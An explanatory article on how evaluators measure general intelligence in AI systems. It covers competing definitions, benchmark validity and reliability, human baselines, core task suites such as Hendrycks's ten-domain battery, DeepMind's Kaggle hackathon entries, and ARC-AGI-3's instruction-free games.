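# Multi-tier evaluation of general intelligence in AI systems

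## What general intelligence means in a test, and the four tiers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than one that does a single job, such as playing chess. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Shane Legg co-wrote, reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and that Legg arrived at it independently in 2001. Multi-tier evaluation is an attempt to judge how general a system's intelligence is by combining several kinds of test, because no single kind is enough.

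Intelligence has no equivalent of a thermometer. As Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters*, researchers have to build proxies, meaning tasks on which results should rise and fall with intelligence. Any set of these tasks is a small sample of the tasks someone could have written, and the way of sampling matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers.

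To call a system generally intelligent, an evaluator has to infer abilities from the test items the system solved, then infer general intelligence from those few abilities. Statistics helps with the first inference. For its report AI 800-3 (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 22 language models on three popular question sets and used regression models to estimate their "generalized accuracy", roughly the success rate to expect beyond the questions in those sets.

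Inferring general intelligence from abilities is harder. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have had a general capacity to learn, and could have used it to learn much else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this inference fails for machines because engineers can build the chess skill in directly, in which case the skill largely reflects the engineers' intelligence.

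### Six terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. Similarly, in a driving test, all candidates perform the same manoeuvres and the examiner marks them from the same sheet. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark for language models, consists of grade-school word problems and is used as a proxy for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Each answer that matches the key exactly earns a point. Usage varies, however, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, calls such a set an "evaluation".

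Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A physics exam in a language the pupil barely reads has low construct validity, because the marks mostly reflect reading. A similar problem arises when a benchmark requires a strict answer format, because a language model can solve the problem and still lose the point for layout. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 21.1% had such format requirements. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were for concepts whose meaning researchers dispute.

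Reliability is the consistency of a score when nothing about the test-taker has changed. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is reliable but still wrong, so a reliable test is not necessarily valid. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, which makes reliability a particular concern. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same model as a coding agent, which works through programming tasks step by step with tools. The overall score varied little, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, but 16 of the 32 underlying test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

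*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result: 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict across three repetitions, and averaging removed most of the noise. A total score can therefore be reliable even when the verdict on a single task is close to chance. Repeatability can also depend on how the evaluator reaches the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking's test-retest figure on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, was 95.9 through the API and 77.5 through the chatbot. For Claude Haiku, the gaps were small, and the chatbot figure was sometimes higher.

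A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the AI system. It puts the system's score in context, as a growth chart does for a child's height. The group must be defined because a system can beat a random sample of adults and lose to specialists on the same questions. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human comparison.

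A held-out set consists of test items that evaluators keep from developers so that nobody can train a system on them, much as schools keep exam papers secret until the exam. This guards against contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. Comparing scores on public and held-out items gives a rough check for it. On the benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical order), and scores differed by 2.7 points on average. Widespread memorisation of the public tasks would probably have produced a wider gap.

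The harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its inputs, memory and tools. Burnell and colleagues argue that if the harness raises a model's score, crediting the model with more intelligence is like deciding that a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and outsiders cannot always separate them. But what a test measures can then change with the harness. For example, questions about historical events no longer test memory if the system has a search engine.

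### Three definitions that lead to different tests

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had given and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which is any rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that determines what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for guessing the number of heads. Always guessing "one" is right half the time, and no strategy does better. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.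 The definition caps this total at 1, which keeps the sums finite and avoids a separate setting for how much future rewards count.

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that stay within the cap. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted total.

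Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but anyone marking an intelligence test would call 58 wrong. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns gets more reward on average. The weighting also lowers the scores of specialists. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excels in one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight and fails nearly everywhere else, so it scores below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

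Nobody can compute the sum, because there is no general way to confirm that a program is the shortest one for its job. That would require knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever, with no general method for telling which. A computer can keep finding shorter programs and improving its estimate of $K$, but it can never confirm that it has found the shortest one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and set out to build a practical test from it. There are also infinitely many environments, so any real test has to use a sample. Legg and Hutter sketched a test that generates random programs, uses each as an environment, and weights the agent's results by program length.

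The weights are based on program length, which depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the programs. Switching machines changes $K$ by no more than a constant, but that can be enough to reorder two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and conceded that they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting. This objection is serious because the weights strongly affect the score. An agent that is superb in complicated environments and mediocre in simple ones gets little credit under this formula, but could rank first under a different weighting.

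Chollet's complaint about measuring performance is more basic. Skill at a task reflects what a system already knew and how much it practised, and a developer with enough data can "buy" nearly any level of it. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Simplified, a task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

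and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with each task weighted by how much the evaluator values it. Priors are the relevant information in the system before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Other things equal, a system that reaches the same skill from half as much of the two together scores twice as high.

Generalisation difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much one must add to the simplest solution from training (and to what the system already contained) to get a solution that works in the test. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked false and 0.15 marked true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The test point is −0.1, and its correct label is true, so the simplest rule fails. A learner that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one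 would get it right. If nothing must be added, the task contributes nothing to the score, however impressive the performance looks, so a system that could already do everything on the list at the start would score poorly.

Chollet did not present this as the "one true" definition, and it again relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so evaluators can only approximate it. The best-known tests in its spirit are abstract puzzles and games, most recently the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built from one class of puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. This warning applies more to the benchmarks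 than to the definition, which leaves the range of tasks open.

A third definition compares AI systems with a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Versatility is breadth across abilities, and proficiency is depth within each. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialist professional know-how, and it does not require the combined knowledge of all educated people. Evaluators can apply it with a battery of tasks sorted by ability and modelled on the ones psychologists give to people. However, the definition is not neutral between kinds of mind. Burnell and colleagues, who also use human cognition as their reference, expect that some human faculties will turn out not to matter for machines, and they note that some machines already have abilities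 that people lack, such as perception by laser ranging.

All three definitions give the same verdict on Deep Blue, but they differ on a language model trained on a large part of the world's text. Legg and Hutter would count any reward it earns, however it acquired the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues would credit its knowledge as one ability among several, while Chollet would judge its skill relative to all the knowledge and training it had been given. The definitions also differ on people. A well-educated adult automatically meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whereas Legg and Hutter thought that a human might not score very high on theirs compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Two evaluators using different definitions can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system even if both measure it correctly.

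### The four tiers

Evaluators have built very different instruments in response. This table sorts them into four tiers, each a distinct kind of evidence.

| Tier | Question | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core task suites | How well does the system do across the main cognitive abilities? | A broad set of tasks, ideally with a human baseline | A cognitive profile: scores listed ability by ability |
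| Adaptive challenges | Can the system handle something unfamiliar? Or, where the test adapts: how hard a question can it answer? | New environments, or questions picked in the light of earlier answers | Success and efficiency in learning, or an estimate of ability |
| Longitudinal tests | What happens to performance over time? | Long tasks, repeated sessions, or one measurement repeated across dates or model versions | Length of task completed, amount retained, or a trend |
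| Aggregate metrics | What do many scores amount to together? | Results from many tasks or benchmarks | One number, ideally with its uncertainty |

Core task suites fit the definition that compares a system with an educated adult, and the unfamiliar environments in the adaptive tier fit Chollet's definition. "Adaptive" can also mean that the test adjusts to the system, which allows measurement with fewer questions and doesn't depend on a particular definition of intelligence.

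The case for a longitudinal tier comes from Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that a general system has to learn and change, but most proposed tests measure it at a single moment. They wanted evaluators to record how fast a system learns, what it retains, what it carries over to new tasks and how badly new learning interferes with old.

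Aggregate metrics only combine existing results. They are the closest practical counterpart to Legg and Hutter's sum and have the same problem, because someone has to choose the weights or estimate them with a statistical model. Estimated weights may not produce a meaningful measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models and found that the main factor standard methods extract from such scores appears to be largely a proxy for model size. To correct for this, Kearns modelled size separately as an influence on ability, and used ability to explain the scores.

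The four tiers are a way of sorting existing work, not an agreed standard. The field is still settling much more basic questions. NIST wrote in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a "layered" approach, but its layers include attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps its users, which fit none of the four tiers. Bieger and colleagues thought the search for a standard test battery "futile" and asked instead for a theory of how to construct tests for a given system and purpose.

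The tiers also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues list storing new information in long-term memory among the abilities of an educated adult. This ability belongs in a core task suite, but testing it requires coming back later to see what the system has kept.

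## Core task suites and the human groups they are compared with

To build a core task suite, an evaluator lists abilities, writes tasks for each one, keeps the items away from developers and gives the same tasks to people. It is hard to write a task that depends on one ability and little else. In one working-memory item from Hendrycks and colleagues, the test-taker has to put the nonsense words among "fleep", "zorp", "glim" and "chair" in alphabetical order. A system that answers "chair, fleep, glim, zorp" has remembered all four words and sorted them correctly, but it gets the item wrong because "chair" is a real word.

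The format of any single task can raise or lower scores, in people and machines alike, so evaluators need many tasks. Burnell and colleagues want every task to target a specific ability, and each ability to have several tasks in different formats, such as multiple choice and free response, or text and images. If a system does well in four formats and badly in a fifth, the fifth format is a more likely cause than a lack of ability. Burnell and colleagues also want the difficulty to run from easy tasks up to the limit of human ability, since AI systems still fail some tasks that people find easy. The tasks should be held out, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

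Burnell and colleagues judge existing benchmarks insufficient by this standard. Good benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but many are fully public, which exposes them to contamination.

### Ten domains from human intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. The theory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. People with large vocabularies usually know more facts, and people who are good at mental rotation are usually good at paper folding, but vocabulary and rotation are more weakly related. A factor analyst would summarise this pattern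 as two abilities, one verbal and one spatial.

CHC theory arranges such abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning below those. By the 2000s, the publishers of almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests had moved towards this scheme, openly or tacitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and assessed OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

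| Domain (maximum 10%) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematical ability | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and available flights | 0% | 7% |
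| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
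| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These results are out of date because newer models have replaced both. The project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only these two models in August 2026.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-4, and 13 of those points came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Another 12 came from tasks that involve images or sound: four in visual processing, six in auditory processing and two in working memory. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could process neither images nor sound. Much of the improvement therefore reflects new kinds of input and output, and a system without them loses points in several domains at once. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap; understanding a film, for example, requires hearing, vision and working memory.

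The most striking result is that neither model earned a point for long-term memory storage. The tasks include summarising the end of a draft novel that the user shared yesterday and describing the main conflict in a film from last weekend. Developers get around this weakness by putting everything relevant, sometimes an entire codebase, into the text that the model reads at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to compensate for a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

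They see web search as a similar workaround for poor retrieval. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding made-up answers. One example question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought there.

Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and left evaluators to use the best tests available at the time. Specifying tasks makes the battery harder to train for, and it won't go out of date when developers master a particular dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones to guard against contamination. Anyone can grade a system by hand, but two careful graders can choose different tests and reach different totals. The researchers accept this drawback and say that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Marks are also reported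 in whole percentage points, so small differences between two totals mean little.

*A Definition of AGI* accepts that other weightings could be reasonable and recommends publishing the ten scores beside the total. A system could reach a total of 90% while scoring zero on storing memories, a deficit the paper compares to amnesia.

### Ten faculties and a percentile for each

Burnell and colleagues cite that battery as an example of existing work, which they think lacks robust comparisons with human performance and doesn't cover all of human cognition. Their own list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching approaches). Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine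 several of these.

Burnell and colleagues justify including generation as a faculty with the example of a tennis player who always picks the best shot but can't hit it. This player would do well on a test of decisions but not on a test of execution.

The two lists draw on overlapping research but differ on speed, social ability and memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it throughout. They list social ability as a faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several domains, with reading faces under vision and understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning. The lists differ most on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues separate working memory from long-term storage and retrieval, as psychologists do for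 people. Burnell and colleagues avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term mechanisms because machines may not have the same mechanisms as people. They would test how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They also count forgetting as an ability, since outdated information gets in the way.

Burnell and colleagues' protocol has three stages: test the system on a broad set of tasks, give people the same tasks, and build a cognitive profile. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school degree. Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people, but also results that bear on real-world tasks, which often require abilities that develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. The participants should get the same instructions, worked examples,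 answer format and tools as the AI system.

For each faculty, the evaluator then calculates the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample.

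This last description is right for each faculty separately, but misleading about whole people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 ($2^{10}$) would be above the median on all of them, and the same share would be below it on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real shares would be larger, but still far below half. A system that just clears the median on every faculty is therefore more evenly capable than most people, though most people would beat it at something.

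Burnell and colleagues draw their strongest conclusion only about a system that scores at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring it to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Even estimating the 99th percentile takes a large sample, because with 100 participants the estimate depends on one or two people.

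The paper does not specify how to combine the tasks within a faculty, and all its profiles are of hypothetical systems. It presents a method, but most of the tests for it did not exist when the paper was published.

### What the Kaggle hackathon produced

Google DeepMind used Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to get some of the missing tests written. Burnell and colleagues announced a hackathon with $200,000 in prizes, open to entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants could try their benchmarks on a set of leading models. One entrant explains the premise in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026): general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in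 its training data.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is the most informative account of an entry. In it, one of the two creators of Turn Bench describes how they won a prize for executive functions. They wanted games with simple rules and a clear winning strategy, so that a model's choices would reveal an ability without depending on mastery of a complicated game.

In the farm games, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or working on a farm that will later produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new plan. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, added "I must finish what I started", and kept building.

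The battle games pit three creatures against three, and the player has to discover which types beat which. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept testing inferior ones until about turn 13, when the game reversed the types' strengths and the model failed to adapt. The account attributes this to weak working memory and inflexibility. That may well be right, but if so, even a game designed around narrow decisions didn't isolate a single ability.

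Cost also shaped the test. A full evaluation covered eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game could last more than 20 turns, with paragraphs of reasoning at every turn, so the creators ended games early. In the farm games, they counted a win as soon as a model switched to the right strategy, because models that did so almost always went on to win. This saving is sensible, but it means the games test only whether a model changes its strategy and assume that it can carry out the new one.

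The human comparison group consisted of five people, all of whom found the battle games easy. Five testers are enough to show that a game isn't absurdly hard, but too few to place a model at a percentile of the adult population. According to the winning account, a good test should either closely resemble the work a model will do or give stable results when the prompts change, and Turn Bench does neither.

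The same author proposes measuring metacognition by making a model bet on its answers, because the confidence it reports when asked may have no influence on its behaviour. Suppose a right answer wins one dollar, a wrong answer loses three and declining to answer costs nothing. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - 3(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. If the model chooses to answer, its confidence is therefore above 75%, provided that it maximizes its expected winnings. By varying the stakes, the evaluator can narrow this estimate and compare it with how often the model is right.

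GAUGE, by Eros GenAI, also dealt with the uncertainty of models. It won one of the four grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. This opinion piece repeats a complaint from the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. It doesn't name the entry or identify a fault in its tasks, so it is poor evidence about the benchmark's quality. That quality depends on whether the tasks measure what they should and how people do on them, regardless of whether AI wrote the entry.

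### A scale from child development

The Tong Test, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), is based on how children develop. BIGAI's *General Testing* sets out six dimensions: vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and value. Evaluators compare a system's performance with stages of childhood, such as ages three to four and five to six. The system acts in a simulated home, where it might have to tidy a room or decide for itself what needs doing. The software can generate and combine scenes at random, which makes memorised solutions less useful.

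BIGAI's value dimension is unusual in that it tests a system's ethics, emotions and grasp of social norms, and whether its values stay stable when circumstances change. Hendrycks and colleagues have no comparable domain. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's alignment with human values as a matter of what it tends to do, which they consider important but separate from cognitive ability.

BIGAI's leaderboards also show why a score is hard to interpret without a human result for comparison. On household tasks inspired by early childhood, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 24.53 and GPT-5 has 21.54. The five leading entries are all models, so a reader can't tell from them how a small child would score. Another leaderboard, for tasks that software generates to suit an unfamiliar home, includes a human baseline of 74.74. OpenAI's o3 comes fairly close with 67.70, and GPT-5 scores 60.76.

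The evidence so far is against the assumption behind an age scale, that machines gain abilities in roughly the same order as children. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, including calculus, which is years beyond a five-year-old, but it still trailed people on BIGAI's tasks in unfamiliar homes. Describing such a system as "age four" or "age eighteen" would hide most of what is interesting about it. The household tasks are still useful because they require movement, perception and planning together.

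### Which people?

The same test score can place an AI system above or below most people in a comparison group, depending on the group chosen. Suppose that adults average 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, that specialists average 80, with a standard deviation of 8, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A system that scores 70 would beat about 91% of adults but only about 11% of specialists.

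The human score also depends on how results are summarized in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unstated rule from a few examples. Ordinary people average 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, but each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts, which makes the group's combined score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%. If the competition's private puzzles are about as hard as the ones people took, this entry is far better than the average person but falls short of the group's combined score.

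A group can achieve a combined record of this kind even when each member fails many of the puzzles. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If five people each had a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of one another, at least two of them would solve it about 91% of the time. With ten people, the figure would be 99.8%. The ARC Prize Foundation used the result to establish that people can solve the tasks without special training. It works well for this purpose, but it doesn't measure what any one person can do.

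Even a reasonable restriction on the sample can move a system across a threshold. Suppose a system outperforms 60 of 100 adults, including all 20 who lack an upper secondary education. If those 20 are excluded, the system outperforms 40 of the remaining 80, and it drops from the 60th percentile to the median. Burnell and colleagues have good reasons for their education requirement, but it means that "better than half of people" refers to half of a more educated group.

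Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension they test, and that a college degree alone wouldn't be enough. Many graduates would presumably fall short, perhaps in music or calculus. A system that scores 95% could therefore be more capable overall than most well-educated adults and still not count as AGI.

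It makes sense to choose the human comparison group according to the decision being made. An employer who wants to know whether a system can take over a radiologist's work needs to compare it with radiologists, because almost any trained system would look impressive next to a representative sample of adults. The representative sample is better for judging whether a system has the general abilities of a person, since no real person could match experts on every task.

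### Do human abilities divide machines in the same places?

CHC theory describes differences between people. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if some people have more of it than others, and the groupings it yields reflect human brains and schooling. Machines have a different history, so their abilities may not group the same way. Someone who can do calculus can also count the letters in "strawberry", so nobody tests for it. Language models have sometimes failed at such questions because their software converts text into chunks before they process it, so they don't receive the individual letters.

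The main objection to building a suite from human abilities is that the abilities that distinguish people from one another need not distinguish machines, and a task that reliably indicates some ability in a person may indicate much less in a machine. There is some evidence for this in the leaderboard scores that Kearns analysed, which model size seemed to dominate. Model size has no obvious equivalent in human test results.

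Hendrycks and colleagues' own results also show that a model can do well on some abilities in a human category and fail at others. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all four points for speech recognition and two of three for its voice, but none for hearing individual speech sounds, keeping a rhythm or judging music. A person who transcribes speech perfectly can normally also tell whether two words rhyme. The model's 6% for the domain combines high scores with zeros, so it doesn't describe any of the individual abilities. One model's results can't establish how abilities group together in machines generally.

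In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is to conclude that a machine works as a human mind does because it performs at a human level. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions by participants in psychological experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its creators presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

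Da Pelo and colleagues tested this interpretation on the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. They gave other language models a description of the task's structure but no special training on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur was reported to, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without this training could also match Centaur's reported similarity to human brain activity. If systems that are not proposed as models of the mind can do this, a close fit to human behaviour is weak evidence of a human-like mechanism.

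Burnell and colleagues largely avoid this criticism because their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They answer the broader objection by saying that they chose people as the reference point. If a system trails people on any of the ten faculties, it can't match the generality of human intelligence, however it works internally. This reply justifies the comparison, but it doesn't show that a high score on planning tasks predicts good planning elsewhere. Decades of research connect people's test results to their success at work, but there is very little such research on language models, as the Turn Bench account points out. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice, but they agree that researchers still have to demonstrate it.

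Hendrycks and colleagues depend more heavily on the human scheme. Their best defence is that they test narrow abilities separately, so strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. If the scheme's groupings turn out to be wrong for machines, the finding that GPT-5 transcribes speech well but can't keep a rhythm would still hold. However, sorting these abilities into ten equally weighted domains would no longer be justified, and neither would the total score based on them.

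Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of capability contortions is harder to defend against the objection. Calling a long context window a workaround for missing memory assumes that real memory works differently. If only results count, as Burnell and colleagues hold, a system that can tell you what you discussed last week remembers it, whether it stored the conversation in its weights or reread a transcript. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the workaround stops working when material accumulates for weeks. This is probably the better argument, and an evaluator can test it without settling what memory is, by lengthening the delay and adding more to remember.

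### What a suite leaves out

Learning over time is hard to test in a task suite. Burnell and colleagues want a general system to acquire knowledge and keep it, but many current systems learn only during training or within a single context. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions about yesterday's conversation and last weekend's film. A suite that runs in one afternoon has to skip these questions or simulate the delay.

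A suite also covers only the abilities that someone thought to list. Burnell and colleagues did include one that people lack, the direct perception of text. People have to see or touch writing, whereas a language model receives it as a separate kind of input. There is no human distribution for this ability, so they require only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. For abilities with no such near equivalent in people, a percentile is meaningless. Creativity is a human ability, but the quality of a new kind of work is so subjective that they doubt anyone can isolate and score it objectively. They instead test some of its ingredients, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas.

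Burnell and colleagues stress that cognitive tests don't replace testing a system on the tasks it is meant to do. A company that wants an AI system to handle insurance claims has to try it on insurance claims. If the system fails, a cognitive profile may help explain why. A weakness in planning, for instance, could plausibly explain trouble with long, multi-step tasks.

An average score can hide inconsistent performance. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that Kelly (2026) presented as a test of reliability in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The questions are simple and everyday, and the exam tests whether a model gets them right every time, as Rojas (2026) explained in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A second hackathon offered $50,000 for tasks that the leading models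 still get wrong. Small differences in accuracy have a large effect on reliability. A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake, compared with about 90% for a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

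## Tests in unfamiliar environments

Evaluators can test for abilities that nobody thought to list by putting a system in an unfamiliar environment, withholding the rules and measuring how quickly it works them out. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the best-known test of this kind. Chollet co-founded the Foundation and designed the benchmark, which follows his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

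ARC-AGI-2 and the version before it consisted of static puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solver sees all the evidence at the start, typically three to five examples. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets evidence only by acting, so it has to decide what is worth trying.

### A game without instructions

The benchmark has 135 small games, which the Foundation calls environments. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Some moves set off a short animation, which the player receives as a series of grids. Nothing else changes until the player acts again, so thinking slowly doesn't put the player at a disadvantage.

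The prompt for AI systems begins: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one public game, ls20, in which the player has to carry a symbol to a goal. The symbol must match a target when it arrives, and touching certain markers rotates or recolours it. Moving uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all these rules by trial and error.

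The Foundation wants the games to test exploration, modeling how the environment works, working out the goal, and planning. A single score covers all four, so a poor score doesn't show which of them the system did badly.

### The design rules

The games may rely only on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the basic understanding of the world that people have from early childhood. Players need to understand that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, that a shape can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers ban letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable things and conventions such as green for "go", to keep the role of prior knowledge small and roughly equal for everyone. They also publish the games under four-character codes instead of their names, which might hint at the goal.

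Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check this, the designers take a program that solves one game and a program that solves another, then ask whether a single program no more than half their combined length could solve both. If it could, the games are probably too similar.

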